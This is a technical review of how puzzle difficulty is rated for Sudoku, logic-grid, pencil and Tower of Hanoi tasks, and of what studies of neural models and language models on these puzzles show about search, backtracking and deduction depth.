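Puzzle software usually grades a Sudoku by the techniques needed to solve it. Sudoku Explainer, a program from 2007, includes more than 20 techniques and gives each a difficulty score, such as 1.2 for a hidden single and 2.3 for a naked single. A puzzle's rating is the score of the hardest technique it requires. Developers usually set such scores from personal experience.

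Many advanced techniques let a solver avoid trying out assumptions. In the XY-wing, for example, a pivot cell can hold only X or Y. One cell that shares a row, column or box with the pivot can hold only X or Z, and another can hold only Y or Z. Whichever value the pivot has, one of the other two cells must be Z, so no cell that shares a row, column or box with both of them can be Z. A solver that knows the pattern can rule out Z in one step, while a solver that doesn't has to assume Z and find the contradiction.

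Pelánek therefore replaces the list of techniques with a count. When singles run out, his program tries each wrong digit in a cell and counts how many singles it must fill in before it reaches a contradiction. The sum of these counts is the cell's refutation score, and the program continues with the cell that has the lowest score. In the grid on the right above, refuting the 3 takes two placements.

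He also measures how much the steps depend on one another by counting the cells that a solver could fill at each point. A puzzle with ten such cells at the start is easier than one with two, even if both need only singles.

A third approach is to count the guesses or backtracks a search program makes. Watanabe (2013), in *Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method*, used about 11 years of processor time to generate puzzles that would require as many guesses as possible. His solver used only naked singles between guesses. The hardest puzzle he found had a search tree of about 100,000 nodes on average, 44 times as many as the puzzle he believed to be the hardest existing one. He later added a note to the abstract saying that people could easily solve the puzzle by hand and that his definition of difficulty was inappropriate. The puzzle is probably easy for people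 because they use techniques his solver lacked, starting with hidden singles.

Denis Berthier, who has written several books on the logic of Sudoku, classifies puzzles by their depth of trial and error. Like Gwynne and Kullmann's measure of hardness for formulas, this depth counts how many assumptions must be open at once. A puzzle has depth 0 if singles solve it, depth 1 if it can be solved by testing one assumption at a time and refuting it with singles, and depth 2 if some of those refutations need a further assumption inside the first.

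As with formulas, a high backtrack count does not imply deep nesting. In every puzzle Pelánek considered, his program could always find a cell where singles refuted every wrong digit, so by this measure none needed a depth above 1.

### Which ratings predict human solving times

Pelánek compared the ratings with average solving times on two websites. One provided 1,089 puzzles with an average of 131 solvers each, and the other provided 731 puzzles with an average of 1,307. The table shows how strongly each rating correlates with solving time, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

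| Rating | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracks by a search program | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of clues | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Cells that stay fixed when constraints are removed | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Number of openings in the early steps | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sum of refutation scores | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Hardest technique required (Sudoku Explainer) | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Last three combined with one other technique rating | 0.84 | 0.95 |

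The third rating uses an idea from the theory of phase transitions. Pelánek removed 45 constraints at random and counted the cells in the puzzle's backbone, which are those that still had the same digit in every solution. Easy puzzles kept larger backbones because they have more redundant routes to the solution.

The number of clues explains only about 7% of the variation in solving times. Puzzles with 17 clues, the minimum for a unique solution, often aren't the hardest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that so few clues can determine the whole grid only if they overlap very little in what they rule out, which tends to create many direct routes to the solution.

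Backtrack counts predict human solving times even less well than clue counts do. They may still be useful for testing models, since a model need not solve puzzles the way people do. But, as with SAT formulas, they measure the effort of one particular program. Pelánek also warns that these correlations depend on the range of difficulty in a dataset, so only the order of the ratings carries over from one dataset to another. That order was nearly the same on both websites.

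### A transformer trained on the solver's order

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudokus. The models wrote the solution one cell at a time, and their training data differed only in the order of the cells in each solution.

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
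|---|---|---|
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| The order in which a solver filled them | 94.2% | 87.2% |

A model that fills cells in a fixed order may have to fill a difficult cell first, making all the deductions that lead to it in one forward pass. In the solver's order, each cell follows from the grid so far by comparatively few deductions. When told which cell the solver would fill next, the third model got 99.0% of cells right, so its main weakness was finding the next solvable cell rather than working out the digit.

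Accuracy was nearly perfect on puzzles with low difficulty ratings and fell to about 50% at ratings between 3 and 3.5. The ratings came from a separate solver that guesses when its techniques fail. Shah and colleagues define the rating in one place as the greatest number of guesses open at once and in another as the average number of guesses.

No puzzle in this dataset requires guessing, because the researchers removed every puzzle that they could not solve with seven standard strategies, including the XY-wing. A high rating therefore means that the rating program got stuck where a more advanced strategy would have worked. The decline shows that the model did worse on puzzles that need harder deductions, but it is not evidence about the model's ability to backtrack.

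Shah and colleagues also gave 3,000 puzzles to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with four solved examples in each prompt. Neither model solved any. They got about 10% of cells right, which is no better than entering random digits.

### Sudoku-Extreme and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang and colleagues introduced Sudoku-Extreme in June 2025 because they considered existing datasets too easy. Basic techniques solve every puzzle in the most widely used dataset. They combined about 1.1 million easy puzzles with 3.1 million that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard, and split them so that no test puzzle is a rearranged copy of a training puzzle. They measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a solver that uses propositional logic to reduce guessing, backtracks. The average is 22 times per puzzle.

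The average for Sudoku-Bench, a collection of handmade puzzles, is only 0.45. Its puzzles can still be hard, because a program may need almost no guessing to solve a puzzle that depends on a hard-to-find deduction. This fits the weak correlation between backtracks and human solving times.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, is one of the architectures that feed their internal state back into the network instead of writing out steps. It updates its state in up to 16 rounds, called segments, and can propose digits for all 81 cells after each one. Within a segment, one part of the network updates its state more often than another.

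After training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles. A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass solved none, and it reached 16.9% even with 3.8 million training puzzles. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 also solved none. The comparison with them is uneven, because this version of HRM was trained for Sudoku alone and Claude had a context of only 8,000 tokens. The three language models also date from early 2025, so these results are for an earlier generation.

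Wang and colleagues examined HRM's intermediate grids and thought they resembled depth-first search, with the model trying a possibility and backtracking at dead ends. They did not claim to have identified the algorithm HRM uses.

### The case for guessing

Ren and Liu (2026) examined the same model in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and concluded from several unexpected findings that it guesses.

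HRM sometimes fails on puzzles that are almost complete. Ren and Liu took solved grids and blanked out one row or just one cell. On these puzzles, HRM often found the solution in the first few segments and then changed it to a wrong one. Its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time. More rarely, it never found the missing digit, even when only one cell was empty. HRM's design doesn't force it to copy the given digits, so it can also overwrite those.

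This matters because the training method assumes that HRM reaches a fixed point, a state that the network maps to itself, once it has found the solution. Ren and Liu trace the failures on simple puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. The failures disappeared when they added an easier copy of each puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in.

Progress on individual puzzles was also abrupt. The error averaged over many puzzles fell smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single hard puzzle it typically dropped quickly at first and then stayed level for many segments. After that, it either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it.

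During these plateaus, the state often stayed near a false fixed point, which corresponds to a wrong grid. In one example, Ren and Liu mapped a true and a false fixed point and started the model from various states around them. The state moved towards the nearer point. If that was the false one, it stayed there for many segments, sometimes permanently.

They then gave HRM more attempts at each puzzle. In one method, they swapped the digits, for example turning every 3 into a 7, and translated the answers back. In the other, they used ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. A run that didn't settle on an answer counted as a failure, and they chose the final answer by a vote among the rest.

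| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Swapped digits | 73.2% |
| Ten saved versions and swapped digits | 85.4% |
| Easier training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Easier training puzzles and ten saved versions | 79.3% |
| Easier training puzzles and swapped digits | 78.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu argue that more attempts should help someone who guesses more than someone who reasons carefully.

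### Does guessing follow?

Guessing does not explain the failures on nearly complete puzzles very well, because a guesser should do best when only one cell is empty. The failures look more like those of a procedure that works only on the kind of puzzle it was trained on, and the fix supports this reading. They show that the original HRM had not learned the rules of Sudoku in a general form.

We would expect many kinds of search to produce sudden jumps. A backtracking solver in a wrong branch can fill in cells for a long time without getting closer to the solution. Once it corrects the choice that led there, propagation may fill most of the grid. Ordinary depth-first search would therefore count as guessing under Ren and Liu's distinction between guessing and approaching the solution gradually.

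The gain from repeated attempts is also ambiguous. Conventional solvers often benefit from restarting with different random choices, because one bad early choice can waste a lot of time. HRM's attempts also do not behave like independent draws. If each of nine attempts had an independent 55% chance of success, at least one would succeed on more than 99.9% of puzzles. Wrong grids would rarely agree, so the vote would nearly always be right. The actual score with swapped digits was 73.2%, so HRM must have failed repeatedly on the same puzzles.

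The effect of swapping digits is better evidence against rule-based reasoning, since a swap should make no difference to a model that applies the rules. HRM's training data included puzzles with swapped digits. But, as with DPLL, swapping digits can also affect a real search if the number of steps is limited.

The false fixed points suggest a more specific explanation, that HRM may be doing something like local search. Local search starts from a complete but faulty grid and keeps making small changes that reduce the number of conflicts. It gets stuck when every small change would add conflicts. Ren and Liu counted repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes and found that a false fixed point lay in a shallow minimum of this count, which rose slightly on the way to the true solution before falling to zero. They warn that it is too early to say that HRM minimises such a quantity. If it does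 something similar, it is searching, but without the record of choices that backtracking requires.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a different description in September 2026. They call HRM's method "constraint-aware iterative refinement" of a solution specific to each puzzle. Instead of only observing the internal states, they changed them and measured the effect on the answer:

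- Erasing the slow part's state at a single step lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points at the first step and by 26 points at the last, so this state becomes more important as the solution develops.
- Freezing that state from the start cost 9.1 points, while freezing it halfway through cost very little. Freezing the fast part's state made almost no difference.
- Replacing the slow part's state with one from another puzzle moved the answer towards the other puzzle's digits.

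These experiments are good evidence that HRM builds up a solution over several steps, but weaker evidence that it checks the constraints. Rodrigues and Kang could tell with about 88% accuracy from HRM's internal state whether a cell violated a row, column or box rule. But removing the directions in the state that carried this information had no more effect than removing random ones, so HRM may not have been using the information in that form.

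The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rodrigues and Kang report smooth improvement averaged over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu also found smooth improvement on average. The jumps appear only in individual puzzles. Both sets of results fit a model that repeatedly revises a complete grid, often gets stuck, and sometimes breaks free. An ordinary transformer applied 16 times in a row did slightly better on Sudoku than HRM, so the repetition seems to matter more than HRM's division into fast and slow parts.

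### Training on written backtracking

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a small language model on hard Sudokus with about 20 clues. One model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including the wrong turns, while the other learned only from the steps that led to the solution. At test time, with the same computing budget, the first model wrote out one long search and the second made many separate attempts, succeeding if any of them was right.

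The backtracking model solved more Sudokus at every model size tested, from 3 million to 144 million parameters. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew. Longer searches brought smaller gains, which Qin and colleagues attribute partly to the model's difficulty keeping track of the states it had already visited. R1 had a similar problem when searching through 3-SAT formulas.

On CountDown, by contrast, the model trained without backtracking did better, and its lead grew with model size. In this game, the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Qin and colleagues suggest that backtracking helps more when the search tree is deep, as in Sudoku. CountDown has only 1,152 possible paths, so separate attempts can cover a large share of them.

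However, the training examples also differed in quality. The search program that produced them solved about 98% of the Sudokus but only 57% of the CountDown games, and a model that imitates a poor search takes on its limits. Reinforcement learning, tried only on CountDown, raised the backtracking model's score to nearly 70%, above that of the program it had imitated. Written backtracking can therefore help on Sudoku, but the comparison doesn't establish that tree depth is the reason.

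### When the rules alone determine the answer

A unique solution protects Sudoku against lucky guesses, but it creates a problem if the model gets help following the rules. In *constrained decoding*, a program restricts a model's output to text that meets certain conditions. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) presents such a program for diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of from left to right. At each step, the program uses the model's scores for each blank to find the best complete answer that violates no constraints.

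With this program, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solved all 900 puzzles in a set of 4 × 4 Sudokus. Su and Zhang then replaced the models' preferences with equal scores for every digit. The program still solved all 900, because only one grid per puzzle satisfies the rules and the clues. The perfect score is therefore not evidence of the models' ability. When the program enforced only the clues and the use of digits from 1 to 4, the models solved 27% and 34% of the puzzles. The puzzles have between 4 and 12 clues, and those with 12 are very easy because only four cells are empty.

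Su and Zhang audited five standard benchmarks for constrained decoding in this way and found that simple rules could match the published target in three, including Sudoku. The other two, graph colouring and the placement of queens on a chessboard, often have several valid solutions to a problem but score answers against a single reference solution. The reference for the queens was the first valid solution in a fixed order in all 405 cases checked. A two-line program reproduced the reference colourings in all 309 cases.

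The same check applies to any model that can run code or call a solver. If the tool can find the answer from the rules and clues, a correct grid shows at most that the model stated the puzzle correctly. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, translated menus into clauses for MiniSat to solve.

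## Logic grids and pencil puzzles graded by a solver

A logic grid puzzle, like a Sudoku, has exactly one solution, but it states its constraints in sentences. For example, several people live in a row of numbered houses, and the task is to work out where each person lives, what they drink, what their hobby is and so on. For the benchmark *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles and graded their difficulty partly by how often a constraint solver ran into contradictions.

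### A grid with three houses

One of their examples has three residents (Eric, Peter and Arnold), three drinks (milk, water and tea) and three hobbies (photography, cooking and gardening). There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
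6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Each step of this solution follows from facts already established. By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so the milk drinker can't live in house 1. Clue 6 excludes house 2, which leaves house 3. Eric therefore lives in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Arnold can't live in house 1, and Eric lives in house 3, so Arnold lives in house 2 and drinks water. Peter therefore lives in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer can't live in house 1 or 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

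Now suppose that a puzzle has these clues instead:

- Eric lives next to the milk drinker.
- The milk drinker lives next to the cook.
- Eric is not the cook.

None of the clues rules out a house for anyone by itself, so we have to assume a position and test it. If the milk drinker lives in house 1, the only neighbouring house is house 2. Eric and the cook would both have to live there, which contradicts the third clue. House 3 fails in the same way, so the milk drinker lives in house 2. Someone who sees that the milk drinker needs two different neighbours can skip the assumption, just as a Sudoku solver who knows the XY-wing can skip a similar one.

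### Candidate grids and Z3 conflicts

To make a puzzle, Lin and colleagues' program fills in a random grid and lists the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues at random for as long as a SAT solver confirms that only one solution remains.

Their first measure of difficulty is the number of ways to fill in the grid before reading the clues. With N houses and M attributes, each attribute can be arranged in N! ways, so there are (N!)^M candidate grids. The example has 6³ = 216, and the largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about 1.4 × 10^17. This number is a poor guide to how much search a puzzle needs. If every clue named a house, as in "the tea drinker lives in house 3", even a large grid would need no search.

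The second measure is the average number of conflicts, or contradictions, that Z3 reaches on a puzzle. Z3 is a widely used solver that guesses, propagates and learns from contradictions, and Lin and colleagues ran it 32 times on each puzzle. Since every puzzle has a solution, Z3 can reach a contradiction only after a wrong guess. An average of zero means that in 32 runs it either never had to guess or always guessed correctly. Lin and colleagues say that such puzzles can "typically" be solved by forward chaining, direct deduction from known facts, but an average of zero doesn't guarantee this. If the formula has one variable for each pair of a value and a house, most variables are false in the solution, so a solver that tries "false" first will often guess correctly.

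The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved completely, grouped by the number of candidate grids.

| Model | Below 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Above 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
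| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity". Search explains only part of it, because larger grids also have more clues to read and more cells where a mistake can make the answer wrong. Comparing puzzles of the same size but with different conflict counts would better isolate the effect of search.

### Model size, repeated attempts and hidden reasoning

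These results are now out of date, but their comparisons between ways of using more computation are still useful. Making the model larger helped only on small puzzles. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B version and solved twice as many of the smallest puzzles, but both failed on nearly all puzzles with more than a million candidate solutions.

Repeated attempts helped more, if any correct attempt counts as a solution. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of all puzzles in one attempt and 69.1% in at least one of 128 attempts. The 99.7% score on the smallest puzzles means little, since 128 random grids would include the solution about 81% of the time. Chance can't explain the scores of 92.9% and 49.0% on the next two groups. GPT-4o could evidently solve many of these puzzles but rarely got through one without a mistake. Picking out the correct attempt was harder. A majority vote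 over 32 attempts raised the overall score only to 38.0%, and asking GPT-4o to find the mistakes in its own answer raised it to 33.0%.

The reasoning model o1-preview wrote about 5,350 hidden tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 visible ones for GPT-4o. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, it used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict, and the number levelled off above 30 conflicts. This is some evidence of search but not conclusive, because puzzles with more conflicts also tend to be longer.

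### Newer scores and ZebraExtreme

In June 2026, the highest score on the official ZebraLogic leaderboard was still 91.7%, from o3-mini at high effort, a model released in January 2025. This is probably because the leaderboard lacks newer entries, not because newer models can't score higher. The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published ZebraLogic scores.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports the leaderboard score and introduces ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 larger puzzles. They range from seven houses with five attributes to eight houses with ten, or from about 10^18 to 10^46 candidate grids. Four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters solved between 0% and 1.25% of them without help. On every puzzle, gpt-oss-20b reached the limit of 30,720 tokens before giving an answer, so its score of zero shows only that it needed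 more tokens.

The same model solved 84.75% when it could use a solver. It translated each clue into a function call, and the solver looked for a set of options that met every requirement exactly once. If the solver found no solution or more than one, the translation contained a mistake, and the model had to revise it. As with GPT-4 Turbo and MiniSat, the score measures how well the model translates the clues, because the solver does the searching.

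Token limits can matter more than puzzle size. With the same method, gpt-oss-20b solved only 33.5% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles when limited to 4,096 tokens, even though these puzzles are smaller than any in ZebraExtreme.

### TopoBench: the same rules at greater depth

In *TopoBench* (March 2026), Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues tested nine models on six kinds of grid puzzle, with 50 puzzles of each kind at each of three difficulty levels. The rules stay the same across levels, but the generator's difficulty setting controls how much deduction a puzzle needs when solved without backtracking. The table gives the percentage solved by GPT-5 Mini at high effort, the best model overall.

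| Puzzle | What the solution must satisfy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Runs of filled cells match the numbers for each row and column | 92 | 90 | 44 |
| Undead | Monsters visible along lines of sight, some reflected by mirrors, match the counts | 88 | 80 | 52 |
| Bridges | Bridges match the islands' numbers and join all islands | 90 | 72 | 44 |
| Flow Free | Paths join matching dots and fill the board without crossing | 66 | 22 | 2 |
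| Galaxies | Each region is symmetrical around its centre | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Loopy | Edges match the numbers and form a single closed loop | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 71 | 44 | 24 |

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 60%, 35% and 9%, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 58%, 37% and 10%. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the decline to deduction depth because the boards grow "only modestly". But most boards grow from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10, quadrupling the number of cells, so size could explain a good part of the decline. A cleaner test would vary the depth setting on boards of the same size.

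With the standard prompts, which draw the board in text characters, no model solved a medium or hard puzzle in Galaxies or Loopy. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that rules about the whole board, such as forming a single loop, are harder than rules that a model can check a few cells at a time. Much of the difficulty with Galaxies, however, came from reading the board. A model's tokenizer can split the text characters unevenly, so that one token covers parts of two cells. When the researchers wrote the same boards as comma-separated integers, the average Galaxies score across the three levels rose from 5% to 37% for Gemini and from 1% to 29% for DeepSeek. Loopy scores improved much less and stayed below 25% for all three models, which fits the explanation about whole-board rules better. The integer format lowered all three models' scores on Undead.

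### Planting errors to find the cause of failure

To find out why models fail, Maniparambil and colleagues first had GPT-5 Mini label the mistakes in DeepSeek's reasoning. Across 455 failed attempts, DeepSeek repeated the same reasoning without progress in 33%, committed early to a wrong configuration in 32%, and made a move that broke a rule in only 4%.

They then tested the effect of each kind of error by giving DeepSeek roughly the first 15% of a solution, either intact or with that error inserted, and having it continue. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 300 Bridges and 300 Undead puzzles.

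| Planted error | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path from the first move | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Move that breaks a rule | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Board that doesn't match the listed moves | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Repetition is common in failed attempts but seems harmless, while the rarer rule violations harm performance. These experiments are better evidence of cause than the labels, because only the planted error differs. They also test backtracking fairly directly, since a model that could reliably recognise and undo a wrong start would perform almost as well when given one.

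### Pencil Puzzle Bench: checking the board during the solution

If models often miss their own rule violations, a program that reports them should help. Waugh (March 2026) tested this in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, which has 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku and Slitherlink (called Loopy in TopoBench). A program can check the board after any move and report any broken rule and the cells involved, for example that two shaded cells are touching.

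Waugh gave 51 models each puzzle in a single prompt and asked for the complete list of moves. In a second test, most of the models could make moves one at a time, check the board any number of times and start again.

| Model | Single answer | With checking | Puzzles compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 20.2% | 56.0% | the same 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 28.6% | 33.3% | the same 84 |
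| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 30.0% | 300, then 30 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.3% | 0.0% | 300, then 30 |

The third row compares different sets of puzzles, but Claude also improved on the 30 puzzles used in both tests, from none solved to nine. GPT-5.2 went from 17 solved to 47 out of 84. With extended thinking, Claude solved only four more out of 84, which could be luck, since Waugh ran each test once.

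Timeouts also affect GPT-5.2's scores. At the highest effort, 35% of its single-answer requests ran for at least an hour and then failed without returning anything. Its score of 27.0% on the full set is therefore lower than it could achieve with enough time. Many of its runs with checking also failed, so the improvement from checking could be larger or smaller than measured.

### What an outside check supplies

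The checking program detects broken rules and keeps an accurate record of the board, both of which a search requires. DeepSeek R1 had trouble keeping such a record on 3-SAT formulas. GPT-5.2's improvement suggests that the abilities it lacked included these two.

The program doesn't detect every dead end, though, because a board can obey all the rules so far and still have no solution, like the small Sudoku with a wrong 3. The model has to follow the consequences until a rule breaks, then work out which earlier move caused the problem. GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved no puzzles even with unlimited checks, so detecting violations is not enough by itself.

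TopoBench supports the same conclusion. Half of DeepSeek's answers to hard Bridges puzzles were invalid boards. When a program tracked the board and listed the remaining bridges, legal moves and connected islands, the invalid boards disappeared, but accuracy rose only from 40% to 50%. That is five more puzzles out of 50, too few to be sure of an improvement. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is extracting constraints from the picture rather than reasoning with them. The experiment with input formats supports this more strongly than the one with tools, which left half the puzzles unsolved.

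The runs with checking also gave models more opportunity to reason. Half of Waugh's runs took at least 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221. A model without extended thinking can write out its reasoning between moves, which may explain much of Claude's gain. To separate the effect of checking from that of extra reasoning, a test could give a model the same number of turns and an accurate board but no messages about broken rules.

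### Turning a trace into a graph

Accuracy and length don't show how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (June 2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues convert a model's written reasoning into a graph. Language models extract each claim, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is a 9", and identify the earlier claims it was derived from. Each claim becomes a node, with arrows from its premises, and a program checks it against the puzzle. The length of the longest path is the inference depth of the written reasoning, which may differ from the depth the puzzle requires.

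Their main measure, η (eta), describes how focused the reasoning is. Imagine one unit of flow divided equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the flow splits equally among the claims derived from it. The entropy H measures how widely the total flow is spread. If V is the number of claims in the graph and S is the number needed to state the solution, then

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log S).

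η is 0 when the flow is spread evenly over all V claims, which makes H equal to log V, and 1 when the flow is as concentrated as an even spread over S claims. Suppose a trace contains 100 claims, the solution takes 10 claims to state, and the flow is as concentrated as an even spread over 20. Then η is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.70.

Berdoz and colleagues demonstrate the measure, η, on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees. Qwen3 235B solved one puzzle twice, once directly and once with many detours. Across solved puzzles, η was almost uncorrelated with token count (−0.05). Longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution (a correlation of 0.53). Traces with higher η had more correct claims and made their first mistake later.

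It is less clear how much η adds to simpler measures. The share of correct claims correlates at 0.37 with η but at −0.67 with the number of claims. Berdoz and colleagues argue that the second correlation mainly reflects puzzle difficulty, which is plausible, since harder puzzles produce larger graphs. The graphs also contain errors. In a manual check of 200 extracted inferences, 75.5% were fully correct.

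In these results, output length is a poor guide to quality. On 21 kinds of puzzle, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest, while its average output rose from about 4,200 to 19,900 tokens. Kimi K2 wrote about 61,000 tokens per puzzle at the hardest level and solved 1.0%.

### Telling backtracking from giving up

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) rebuilds each trace as a tree that, unlike a graph of claims, records which assumptions are open. A language model classifies each step, for example as deriving a fact, making an assumption or closing a branch. A program then updates the tree and works out whether the current branch can still lead to the solution.

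In one ZebraLogic trace, Qwen3-8B split a problem into two cases. It dropped the second while it was still possible, and later abandoned the first after finding a contradiction. Only the later switch was proper backtracking. Counting words such as "alternatively" is a common way to detect premature switching, but it can't distinguish these two kinds of switch. About half of the steps it flagged left a branch that really was a dead end.

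Li and colleagues also measured the effect of each mistake on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems. Traces with an unsupported deduction had 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task that had none. Prematurely abandoning a good branch hardly changed those odds, but the model typically spent about 21% of its tokens elsewhere before returning. The second finding is less secure, because human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps flagged as premature switches, compared with 78% of those flagged as unsupported deductions.

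### A generator that raises the difficulty

A fixed set of puzzles stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly all of it. Pati and colleagues designed MathConstraint (May 2026) as a generator that they can rerun with harder settings. The 329 problems described earlier are the harder of its first two sets.

The easier set has 266 problems, of which ten leading models solved 80.5% on average without tools. On the harder set, their average was 42.0%. The reference solver's median time rose from 0.20 to 2.52 seconds. The drop in the models' average comes partly from harder settings and partly from the choice of problems, since the harder set covers 39 types of problem instead of 25 and leaves out any problem that every leading model solved.

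Access to Python and general-purpose solvers raised GPT-5.5's score on the harder set by 14 points to 80.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 52 points to 70.5%. The models could use up to eight rounds of tool calls. When the researchers replayed the recorded runs but stopped them after four rounds, scores fell by up to 37 points. Many successes therefore depended on several attempts at writing and correcting a program.

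Within the harder set, solver time predicted the models' accuracy poorly, with a correlation of only −0.15 between its logarithm and accuracy. This is in line with the earlier results on formulas built to be hard for solvers. Waugh found that the number of moves in a solution is also a weak predictor, explaining about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The amount by which a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves was a better predictor, explaining about 39%. Puzzles whose solutions repeat the same patterns were easier for the models, even when the solutions were long.

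## Tower of Hanoi and other tasks scaled by length

The number of moves in a solution only weakly predicted whether models would solve pencil puzzles, but the most widely debated test of this kind used it as the measure of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) tested reasoning models on progressively larger versions of four classic puzzles and reported that the models' accuracy collapses to almost zero beyond a certain size. Critics replied the same month.

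### Four puzzles and where models failed

- **Tower of Hanoi.** N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The model has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.
- **Checker Jumping.** N red and N blue checkers stand on either side of an empty space and have to swap sides. They can move only forwards, by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
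- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The model has to rearrange two stacks of lettered blocks into a single stack in a given order, with one spare place for a third stack.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, compared DeepSeek R1 with V3, and also tested o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator replayed the moves, and an attempt failed if it contained even one illegal move.

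On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. The table shows roughly where the reasoning models collapsed on three of the puzzles. The last column counts the positions that the rules allow, including dead ends.

| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Possible positions |
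|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 6,561 |
| Checker Jumping, 4 checkers a side | 24 | 630 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | 44 |

The models managed about a hundred moves in one puzzle but failed at eleven in another, so the number of moves cannot be the general reason these puzzles are hard.

### Why a long solution may need no search

A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi without backtracking or choosing between moves. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk, always going round the pegs in the same direction. That direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

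We can work out a move without knowing the ones before it. For example, the third-smallest disk moves every eight steps, at steps 4, 12, 20 and so on, so step 700 is its 88th move. Each disk goes round the three pegs in a fixed direction, so after 87 moves this disk is back on its first peg, and step 700 takes it to the next one. If we count this kind of arithmetic as one step, none of the 1,023 moves depends on any other, and the inference depth is small. Asking for the full list of moves tests how many simple operations a model can carry out without a mistake.

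River Crossing requires the solver to choose among possible moves. Utsho and colleagues give a formula for the number of possible boat loads, which is 21 for six people and a boat that holds two. Only nine of the 21 are safe as a first move. Halfway through the 11 crossings, two people must also return together, which looks like a step backwards.

Checker Jumping lies in between. Few moves are legal at any point, but some lead to dead ends. With two checkers a side, if the red checker next to the gap slides forward and the other red checker follows it, no checker can then move.

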